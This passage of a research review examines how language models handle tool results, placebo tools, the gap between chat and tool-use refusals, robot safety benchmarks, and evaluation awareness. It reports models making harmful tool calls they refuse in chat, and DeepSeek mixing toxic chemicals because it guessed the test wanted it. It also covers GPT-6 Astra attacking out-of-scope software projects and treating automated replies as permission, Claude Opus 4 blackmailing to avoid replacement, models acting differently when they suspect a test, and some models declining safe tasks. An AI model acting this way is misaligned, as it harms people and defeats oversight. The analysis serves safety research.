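| | +0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | +1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
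| Gemma-4-31B | −0.25 | 27% | 26% | not measured |
| | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | +1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

Lightly steering Qwen3-30B along the direction made it accept fewer wrong results and answer correctly more often, while reversing the direction made it accept far more wrong results. The direction therefore has some influence on whether this model accepts a number. With full-strength steering, Qwen accepted almost no wrong results, but it gave no usable answer in 38% of runs and was nearly always wrong in the rest. In Gemma, accuracy fell when the researchers added the direction and rose when they reversed it, the opposite of what one would expect if the direction represented "this result is wrong".

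The researchers supplied the labels for the probes, and the probes may have picked up only an unusual sign or size, as noted earlier, so they don't establish that the models can detect when a result is wrong. A harder test would use only small errors with the right sign. The uneven steering results don't settle the question either, because the researchers steered different layers from the ones they probed.

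The Qwen3 models that wrote the correct value in their reasoning are better evidence that a model knows the answer, at least for sums, because they could have reported that value.

### Checks outside the model

Kaynar and colleagues added a *monitor* to their agents. It combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. After an error appears, the monitor model reviews each further step and can add a correction to the agent's next turn. Before the agent submits its answer, the code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates any totals, averages or counts from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it. The monitor model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. An answer that fails goes back to the agent for one revision.

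The researchers relied on code because an early version, which had a model judge whether answers were fabricated, rejected nearly as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46). In runs with faults, the final version raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the overall gain may have come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. The figures leave out runs in which every tool worked, so they don't show what drawbacks the monitor has in those runs.

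The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. If an agent adds up half of a sales table, the code recalculates the total from the same half and finds no mistake. If a tool returned a wrong bank balance of €1,240.50, an answer repeating it would also pass, because these checks can't compare the tool result with the bank's records.

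Zhang and colleagues tested a check that accepted a tool result only if repeated queries returned sufficiently similar text. It helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but harmed Llama 3.1 8B. When results were heavily corrupted, the check rejected nearly all of the wrong text that Qwen received, and the researchers found no case where it accepted any. The gain was still limited because the agent had to answer from memory after a rejection, and Qwen's score without evidence was about half its score with correct results. Llama scored 2.9 out of 100 without evidence.

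Software can estimate the risk of failure without judging any single result. Zhang and colleagues predicted many failures from simple features of an agent's first search, such as how many words the question and the result had in common, with AUROC scores of 0.80 and 0.85 for two models. The score fell to 0.52, almost chance, when correct results followed a misleading first one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) similarly uses a simple model to turn features of an agent's run into a confidence estimate. Developers could use such an estimate to decide when an agent should consult a second source or ask a person to check.

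### The cost of too much doubt

Models can also trust their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* studied open-weight models that solve mathematics problems with Python. For each of four models on four sets of problems, at least 15% of the wrong answers came after the model had ignored a correct result. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. Python correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18 based on its own reasoning.

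The paper's remedy sets the level of trust separately for each result. It estimates how confident the model was in its code from the probability of the likeliest token at each position:

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

If the score $C$ is at least 0.96, software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it should believe the result. Otherwise, the software inserts a suggestion to improve the code or rethink the solution. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points in the eight models tested. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted Python or so high that it never did. The score measures only the model's confidence in its code, so if the interpreter returned a corrupted result, the software would still tell a confident model to believe it.

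Qwen3-30B's response to the compare instruction gives a rough idea of when extra doubt is worthwhile. When search results were wrong, the instruction cut the share of all runs that ended in the planted answer from 74% to 38%, mostly because the model saw that answer less often. When they were right, it cost 19.2 points of accuracy. Suppose, generously, that every planted answer the model avoided became a correct one, and let $w$ be the share of searches that return wrong results. The instruction then improves accuracy only if

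$$36w > 19.2(1-w), \quad\text{so}\quad w > 0.35$$

Few people would keep a search tool that was wrong more than a third of the time. The instruction barely reduced the other five models' accuracy when search results were correct, so it could improve their overall accuracy even with a much more reliable tool.

How much the bank's assistant should doubt a tool result depends on what it can do after rejecting one. It doesn't know the account balance independently, so doubting the tool's figure helps only if it can consult another record or tell the customer that it couldn't confirm the figure. Doing so is worthwhile before a payment it can't reverse, but if it did so for every routine question, the customer would get little benefit from the tool.

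## Whether a fictional tool changes what a model says and does

The bank's assistant could check a doubtful balance against a second record, but it would have no such check for a tool that was supposed to change the assistant itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models a tool that was supposed to change them but did nothing, like a placebo.

### A placebo tool

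The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each had to submit data that passed a validation check, but the software rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. Nobody told the models that the task was impossible. With every tool call, they had to describe their state in a few words and rate their distress from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider uses terms like "distress" only to describe what the models wrote and makes no claim about feelings.

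In the main condition, the models could also call `reset_state`, which was described as a way to clear internal caches and return the system to a neutral state, and recommended for "elevated processing strain or resistance". It returned a message that the system was back at baseline. In the control condition, the models instead had `check_status`, which returned a message that all services were running normally. Neither tool affected the task. Each model did ten runs in each condition, with about 50 calls per run.

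Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it called the tool with its rating on the next call. After `reset_state`, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). The table shows the change for each model and includes three variations on the experiment.

| Tool | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief wording in description and response | −0.38 | −1.48 | −1.52 | −1.38 |
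| Relief wording in description only | −0.49 | −1.14 | −1.65 | −1.59 |
| Relief wording in response only | 0.00 | −0.90 | −1.61 | −0.63 |
| Relief wording in both, with an instruction to ignore it | −0.48 | never called | −2.41 | −1.12 |
| Neutral tool | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.57 |

Claude Opus showed the clearest effect. Its average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 after the relief tool and was still 2.67 five calls later, while the neutral tool had no effect the ten times Opus used it. For GPT-5.1, the drop after the relief tool wasn't significantly larger than the drop after the neutral one. GPT-5.1's average rating was already 2.08 when it called the relief tool, so it had little room to fall. Grok's ratings also fell somewhat after the neutral tool, and Grok made more than half of the relief-tool calls included in the overall average.

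The models chose when to call the tools, which complicates the comparison. The description of `reset_state` encourages calls when strain is high, and a rating taken at a peak will often fall on the next call anyway. The description of `check_status` doesn't encourage calls at such moments, so the control doesn't fully rule out this effect. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem. Between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth, Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool and 1.26 with the relief tool. Ratings also rose less with the relief tool in the other three models, though only slightly less for Gemini.

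The words the models chose to describe their state changed less than the numbers did. The share of positive labels, such as "calm" or "hopeful", rose from 34.5% before a reset to 39.4% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment measured models' self-reports. The task was impossible, so all 200 runs failed, including those in the variations. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model that reports less distress would persist longer or make fewer mistakes on a task it can finish. The only behaviour that changed was use of the tool itself. Grok made 32.2% of its calls to the relief tool, compared with 10.0% to the neutral one, while GPT-5.1 used both about equally.

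### Separating the description from the response

Two of the variations were meant to test whether the effect came from the tool's description or from its response. Szeider concludes that it came mainly from the description, since a relief description with a plainer response lowered ratings about as much as the full version. The description had a clearly larger effect than the response in Grok, but the difference was borderline in Opus, and the two were equally effective in Gemini.

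The plainer texts also suggested relief. The plain description still included the phrase "a fresh start", and the plain response still stated that the processing state had been reset, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker wording. The description was in the context both before and after the call, so its presence alone can't explain a drop between the two ratings. The drop came after the model had used a tool it had read was good for strain.

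In the third variation, the instructions told the models to rate only their actual progress and to treat any tool language about strain or baselines as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Gemini's figure of −2.41 looks larger than it should because of how the statistical model weights the runs. The simple average was −1.71. Opus never called the tool in its ten runs, and GPT-5.1 called it only 16 times, too few to tell whether the instruction worked.

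Two models still lowered their ratings when directly instructed not to. This counts against the explanation that they did so only because the description implied they should, although a model that follows instructions imperfectly would produce the same result.

### Do the reports change, or the state behind them?

Szeider considers two explanations for the lower rating. The first is that nothing relevant changed inside the model, and it wrote a lower number because that fits a story in which someone has just pressed a reset button. The second is that the wording changed how the model processed the task, and the rating accurately reflected that change. Similarly, a patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill may really have less pain, partly because of how the doctor described the pill.

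The design can't distinguish between these readings because it records only what the models wrote, and both readings predict lower ratings. Finding that the description matters most doesn't help either, since placebos in people also work through the patient's expectations. Looking inside the models wouldn't settle the question by itself, because any new text in the context changes a model's activations. Researchers would need an internal measure of distress validated without self-reports. On either reading, the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

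The earlier sections suggest that the model may also have believed the tool result. This explanation fits either reading. A harness can clear caches or remove old material from a model's context, and a model cannot inspect the machinery it runs on. A lower rating after "processing state reset complete" might then be the same kind of mistake as reporting a wrong bank balance that a tool returned.

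One could test whether it matters that the reset is fictional by adding a version of `reset_state` that works, for example one that makes the harness delete the record of failed submissions. Szeider's experiment had no working version, so it shows only the effect of the wording.

### Rewriting the description or the format

The wording of a tool's description also affects which tool a model chooses. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models two identical tools and added one sentence to the description of one, stating that it was the most effective function for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the other.

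The added sentence contains both a claim and an instruction, so it is unclear whether the models believed it or obeyed it.

Several studies have instead changed the format of tool calls, which is usually a fixed data format such as JSON. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) had models select tools in plain language and found that accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. The method also made choosing a tool a separate step, which may account for part of the gain.

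*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), a replication with 14 models, reported widely varying results. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 43.1 percentage points with plain language instead of structured calls, GPT-5 gained 1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.7. Some of the gains are weak evidence about the effect of format. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored zero with structured calls because it had no built-in support for them.

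*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared JSON calls with calls written as program code, and 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code. Code's advantage grew to 18.8 percentage points on tasks that needed a chain of 12 or more calls. Code can run a whole chain at once, whereas JSON requires another turn for each step, so this comparison also changed more than the notation. Claude Sonnet 5 made no JSON calls when a task required more than about 70 at once.

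These format effects are about competence, and would appear with a real tool as much as with a mock one. The format matters in another way when there is no tool, because chat models given invented tool definitions may write the tool's reply themselves.

### The same request in chat and through tools

Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. If a model refuses to describe an action but carries it out when it has a suitable tool, tests in plain chat overstate how safe it is.

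Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies functions for carrying out each request, and changed the setting one step at a time. They first added instructions written for an agent, then made the tools visible while asking for an answer in prose, and finally told the model to act. The table shows how often the models refused.

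| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
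| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent instructions alone made little difference, but refusals fell in all eight models as soon as the tools were visible. No tool had returned anything at that point, so the content of a result can't have caused the drop. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because a judge model scored the conditions without tools, while software scored the others by looking for calls to the relevant functions. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning where they could.

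The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a probe on activations from chat, and it separated the two kinds of request in the tool setting with AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.91. But the models were less likely to refuse a request with tools than in chat, even when it registered as equally harmful in both settings. This may be because a list of functions suited to a task suggests that the developer has approved it.

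Other studies found similar gaps but had less control over what changed. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The versions with tools explicitly invited the model to use particular functions, so the request changed along with the interface. Command R's figure is low partly because it made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

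A model can refuse a request and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models with mock tools containing invented personal data. The models had tools in every run, although later papers describe the study as a comparison between chat and tools. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended with a refusal and no leaked data, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

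Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message that a model wrote after its last call, so a model might have looked up the records and then declined to share them. The lookup would still be a violation, but the model would have actually withheld the records. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by looking at single turns, in which a refusal can't be a reaction to the result. In that study, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

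The wording of the instructions can affect a model's behaviour as much as the tools do. With the same mock tools, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged it to use tools and in 73% when they reminded it to check that each action was authorised.

### From chat to a robot arm

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) extended the comparison to robots. The benchmark has eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. For example, an operator might ask the robot to light a candle just under a cotton curtain. The model's input always contains the clue to the danger, and if the model declines, the operator presses it to comply up to three times.

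Alt ran each task in six settings. In two, the model answered a chat question, either about an imagined robot or as the robot itself. In another it received an image instead of a description, and in another it wrote a full plan of robot commands in advance. In the last two it worked in a *closed loop*, issuing one command at a time and seeing the outcome before the next. One of these used text reports, and the other used camera images from a simulated arm. The table gives the share of episodes in which the model carried out the dangerous action.

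| Model | Chat, imagined robot | Chat, as the robot | Image | Plan | Closed loop, text | Closed loop, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 1% | 21% | 49% | 48% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 15% | 24% | 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 39% | 59% | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 4% | 10% | 7% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 11% | 21% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
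| All models | 14% | 13% | 24% | 32% | 38% | 47% |

The overall rise from 14% to 47% comes entirely from the three open-weight models. The GPT models stayed safe in the simulator partly by being cautious in general. When the scene offered a safe way to do the task, they still declined or stopped to ask in 84% of closed-loop episodes.

With only eleven tasks, the effects of the individual steps are hard to tell apart. Only the change from prose to an image has an effect clearly larger than chance. The candle task shows how much the form of the information can matter. In the closed loop, DeepSeek declined to light the candle all ten times when a text log gave the curtain's height above it as 7 cm, but lit it all ten times when it had to judge the distance from camera images.

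Missed hazards explain only some of the failures, since the model had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of all unsafe episodes. When models first declined, they went on to comply with the operator in 22% of closed-loop episodes, compared with 10% in chat. Most complied after the operator's first reply, which offered reassurance but no new information about the danger.

### Whether suspicion explains the difference

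A model might behave better in chat because an artificial question makes it suspect a test. To reduce suspicion, Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one. A classifier then found signs of evaluation awareness in the models' reasoning in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek. The figures for the closed models mean little, because the GPT models rarely returned their reasoning and Claude returned only summaries.

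In chats about an imagined robot, DeepSeek suspected a test in 61% of the dangerous episodes and 80% of the harmless controls, so the danger can't have caused its suspicion. In the simulator, it suspected a test in 29% of the dangerous episodes. It acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test (24%) than when it didn't (39%).

Even so, suspicion can't account for much of the difference between chat and simulator. Suppose that suspecting a test really does lower DeepSeek's rate of unsafe actions by 15 points. The rate of suspicion was 32 points lower in the simulator, so the rate of unsafe actions would rise by about 5 points. It actually rose by 78. Even 5 points is probably too high, because DeepSeek was both safest and most suspicious in chat, and other features of chat may have kept it safe.

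Suspecting a simulation doesn't always make a model more cautious. In one episode, DeepSeek described its surroundings as a simulated test in which refusing might be the correct response. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed two chemicals that it knew would release a toxic gas. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images didn't look like photographs.

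### The missing comparison

None of these effects can be attributed to fiction alone. The wording changed in the placebo experiment and the edited descriptions. The format changed in the studies of plain-language and code calls, and sometimes the way the work was divided did too. In the comparisons between chat and tools, the models gained new functions and often new instructions.

As the bank example showed, a model can treat a mock tool differently from a real one only if something in its context hints at the difference. Some studies come close to testing whether such hints matter. In SayDo, the rate of unsafe actions was about the same whether the model advised an imagined robot (14%) or answered as the robot itself (13%). But in both settings the model only wrote an answer and had no action to take.

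A real robot provides a better test. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot's grippers using camera images. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none in its trials on the physical robot.

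Unlike in SayDo, the closed models in this study also refused less once they had a robot. This disagreement may be partly because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues counted refusals, so even a clumsy attempt at a harmful task counted against the model, whereas SayDo counted dangerous actions that the model completed. Sun and colleagues' models also had to specify arm positions, while SayDo's had ready-made skills, such as picking up and pouring, and a command for speaking to the operator.

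The close match between the simulated and physical robots suggests that real consequences didn't make these models more careful. The match was looser when three of the models controlled the arm's joints directly. They refused 31% of simulated trials and 41% of physical ones. Part of that gap came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its physical toaster trials because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. The simulated and real scenes also looked different. The study varied whether the robot was real, but it doesn't report telling the models which one was.

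None of the studies described here included a control that kept the tools identical and varied only whether the model was told they were real. A researcher could give the bank's assistant the same `transfer` function, customer and results in every run, and change only one sentence. In some runs it would say that the function moves real money, in others that the function is simulated, and in others something irrelevant of about the same length. If the assistant asked for confirmation more often when it read that the money was real, that statement would be the cause.

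Telling a model that the money is real may work partly as a hint to be careful, and the model may not believe it. The researcher could ask the model afterwards whether it did, but Szeider's results suggest that the answer might depend on how the tool's description was worded.

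## What models do when they suspect that tool results are simulated

Models sometimes conclude on their own that their tool results are simulated. A bank's assistant, for example, might see an account holder called Test User, write in its chain of thought that the money is probably fake, and carry on working. Whether it then becomes more or less careful depends partly on what it thinks the simulation is for.

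### Two suspicions with opposite effects

A model shows *simulation awareness* when it states a belief or suspicion that its tools or surroundings are simulated, and *evaluation awareness* when the stated belief or suspicion is that somebody is testing it. The two often appear together, because many simulations are tests, but they give a model different reasons to act. An assistant that handles customers' savings may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it thinks the money is fake, because a reckless transfer then seems to harm nobody. If it thinks somebody is judging how it treats customers, it may behave better than it otherwise would.

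Simulation awareness may make a test overestimate how often a model misbehaves, while evaluation awareness may make it underestimate this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explain this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026).

Each suspicion can also occur without the other. A tester may let the assistant work on a live system, and a bank may keep a practice copy of its records that nobody uses for testing. A model may also recognise that it is being tested but be wrong about what the test measures. In a hacking contest, it recognises that the contest measures its skill, but it may not consider that somebody is also checking whether it follows the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore looked for suspicions of an *alignment evaluation*, which tests whether a model behaves as it should.

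These tendencies have exceptions. In Alt's robot tests, all three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected they were being tested, but DeepSeek once mixed two dangerous chemicals because it suspected a test.

It is also hard to tell from a model's words whether it suspects a simulation. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company's chat system in which each employee has a personal agent, and the agents assign the employees to projects. A judge model listed 3,768 sentences from the reasoning of 350 agents that might show awareness of being in a simulation. On a second check, the agent treated the world as constructed in only 38% of them. Most of the others were accurate remarks from inside the simulated world, such as an agent noting that it was the agent of an employee called Dan.

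Taraz and colleagues classified 26% of the agents as suspecting an evaluation. Another 11% remarked only on how the environment ran, usually because its clock moved forward with each tool call. The first group mixes the two suspicions, because it includes agents that asked what the situation was meant to test and agents that treated the people and data as made up. Of its 90 agents, 73 asked about the test and 58 treated the people and data as made up, so at least 41 did both.

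### A hundred simulated hacking exercises

AISI's largest test of this kind records both suspicions and what the models did. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, each based on a security exercise. The model has to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer, and its instructions list the networks it may attack. It usually starts from a compaction summary of a long series of failed attempts. It also appears to have internet access that was left on by mistake.

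The researchers tested whether a model that had run out of permitted options would attack an outside software project to reach its goal. An auditor model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote every tool result, so no command ran and no real project was at risk. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

They published their results for OpenAI's models in September 2026. In November, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which a model stated that its tool results were fabricated and the share in which it reached the last stage of an unsanctioned attack, an attempt to deliver harmful code to the outside project.

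| Model | Runs | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Reached the last stage of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | under 10% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 89% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | under 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | under 10% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | under 10% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | under 10% | 0% |
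| GPT-5.5 | 500 | under 10% | 0% |

The fabrication figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 come from a separate set of 100 runs, because the main set recorded only summaries of the models' reasoning.

Among OpenAI's three models, those that more often stated that their tool results were fabricated also attacked more often. This fits the idea that a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, but three models are too few to show it, and they also differ in ability. Mythos 5 doesn't fit the idea well, because it rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated but attacked almost twice as often as Astra.

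In Astra's runs, the belief didn't always lead to an attack. Astra stated in 89% of runs that results were fabricated, and it reached the last stage in 32%, so in at least 57% it made the statement but didn't reach the last stage. Some of those runs may have ended for practical reasons. Souly and colleagues note that models often ran out of turns while trying to create an account under a false name.

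Not all of the low attack rates indicate restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in their chains of thought was that it would be impractical. For Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Sol and Astra, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the scope of the task. Opus 4.8 also filled its context before the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in a longer test.

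### Fake services and fabricated results

Järviniemi and colleagues counted doubts about internet services separately from doubts about tool results. A model that thinks its tool results are fabricated doubts that anything ran at all, whereas a model that thinks a website is simulated may still believe that its commands are running, for example against a copy of the website on the exercise's network. Real security exercises often include such copies, so a model could be right that a website is simulated even in a genuine exercise.

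All the internet services in these runs were simulated, and most of the eight models considered this possibility in more than half of their runs. They often said in one part of a run that the services were real and in another that they were simulated. Every model except Astra said that the services were real more often than it said they were simulated.

A model can't settle whether a tool result is simulated by checking it with another tool, because the second result may be simulated too. In one run, Mythos 5 examined a security certificate that appeared to belong to the code-sharing site GitHub. It reasoned that no exercise could have such a certificate and concluded that it was connected to the real site. But the auditor model had written both the certificate and the message that it was valid. Opus 5 reasoned more carefully about a similar check, considering that the "ok" it had received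 might be invented.

In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's later models raised this possibility much more often, and they rarely or never attacked. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

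A model may also be able to identify a test without saying so during the task. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, in 45% of cases it answered that the exercise was at least partly an alignment evaluation. The question may have prompted the thought, so these answers don't show that Mythos 5 suspected a test while it worked.

### What GPT-6 Astra noticed and what it imagined

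The September report gives attack rates of 29% for Astra and 6% for Sol, compared with 32% and 7% in November. Astra's September figure comes from five runs per scenario (about 500 in total) and its November figure from three (about 300). A three-point gap between samples of that size could easily be due to chance. Souly and colleagues also describe sorting the runs into stages manually, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues had Opus 5 classify them. The two figures are best treated as estimates of the same rate.

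Souly and colleagues examined Astra's reasoning about simulation in more detail. Astra spotted some of the auditor model's mistakes. In one run, a simulated website used a puzzle to check that its visitor was human, and Astra noticed that the puzzle's code compared text with a true-or-false value, so the comparison could never succeed. A person reading the code could have found the same bug, but real websites also contain bugs.

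Astra also reported errors that did not exist. It counted 63 characters in a file's fingerprint, which should have 64, and concluded that the file was probably synthetic. The researchers counted 64. This error matters because Astra sometimes justified attacking targets by saying they were simulated, and a model could make the same mistake about a real target.

Astra was also inconsistent. Within a single run, it often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues report that it "often" stated that it should treat the effects of its actions as real despite its doubts, but they give no rate. In one run, it wrote that it should "act as if side effects real unless explicitly instructed otherwise". It did not consistently hold back after such statements.

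In some runs, Astra wrote that its target was fake and then attacked it. It may have attacked because it believed the target was fake, or it may have been going to attack anyway and used the claim as a justification. Souly and colleagues consider both possible. They think simulation awareness may have driven some of the attacks, but argue that the behaviour is still concerning because the attacks violated the scope of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

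Astra's requests for permission suggest that it sometimes thought its actions might have real consequences. A model certain that its surroundings were fake would have little reason to ask, unless it also thought its behaviour was being graded. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct in early tests, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The harness always replied with the same automated message, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

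The researchers then ran the same ten scenarios with one extra sentence in the user's message: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra reached the last stage of an attack in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50, and in those four it broke an explicit rule. The auditor model still wrote every tool result, so believing that nothing was real can't have been enough to make Astra attack in most of these runs. Unclear instructions seem to have mattered a great deal. The added sentence may also have made Astra suspect that it was being tested on whether it kept to the scope, but Souly and colleagues don't report whether that suspicion became more common.

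The 89% figure also depends on how researchers search for such statements. Astra's chain of thought is terse and unlike that of earlier models, and tools that scanned whole transcripts missed some of its remarks about simulation. Souly and colleagues found more by examining each message separately.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment, such as an odd tool result, from suspicion caused by the task itself. A model asked to make a decision that no company would currently leave to an AI could reasonably suspect a test even if every tool result were perfect. In a survey of open-weight models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. More realistic tests can still help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release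 by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2's rate of evaluation awareness in simulated deployments was much closer to its rate in real use than its rate in traditional tests was.

### Sorting runs by what the model states

Researchers often study these suspicions by dividing runs according to what the model wrote and comparing its behaviour in the two groups. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 work on agentic misalignment, in which some models placed in a fictional company resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 reportedly blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the scenario was a test.

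A gap this large is a good reason to worry that tests underestimate misconduct, but it doesn't prove that the stated belief caused the difference. For example, a model might reason carefully in half of 200 runs, and careful reasoning might make it more likely both to notice contrived details and to reject blackmail. The gap would then appear even if the suspicion itself had no effect on what the model did.

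| | Blackmail when it suspected a test | Blackmail when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 careful runs | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 100 hasty runs | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| All 200 runs | 10 of 90 (11%) | 55 of 110 (50%) |

Within each row of 100 runs, suspicion makes no difference, but the totals differ by 39 points. The order of events could also be misleading. A model that has already decided to blackmail someone may be less likely to write that the scenario is a test, just as Astra may have decided to attack before it wrote that its target was fake.

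Pooling different models causes a similar problem in the results of Taraz and colleagues. Agents that suspected an evaluation misled their colleagues in 83% of cases (34 of 41), compared with 74% (66 of 89) for agents that stated no awareness of one. But two DeepSeek models supplied 31 of the 41 suspicious agents, and both often misled people whether or not they were suspicious. One did so in 11 of 15 cases when suspicious and 4 of 5 when not, and the other in 15 of 16 and 3 of 4. Taraz and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a large effect of suspicion but not a modest one.

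Sorting by statements also misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unwritten suspicion in six open-weight models, using a probe on each model's activations to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model (0.5 is chance). But its score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would write that it was in a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

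This doesn't show that the models hid what they knew. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, so there were few cases of it for the probe's score to predict. The probe may also have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and real conversations. Either way, we can't assume that models suspected nothing in runs where they stated no suspicion.

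### Changing the belief

A better test of cause is to tell the model what to believe, as in the `transfer` experiment suggested in the previous section. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model organism, a model trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. This one produced a particular marker in its output when a prompt looked like an evaluation. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect.

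The paper's explanation is that the two statements rule out different things, since a deployed model can still be evaluated. The same applies to tools. If the bank's developer tells the assistant that its transfers move real money, the assistant may believe this and still suspect that it is being graded. To remove that suspicion too, the developer would also have to say that nobody is grading it. A model trained to react to signs of evaluation is likely to be unusually sensitive to such statements, so an ordinary model may respond less to them.
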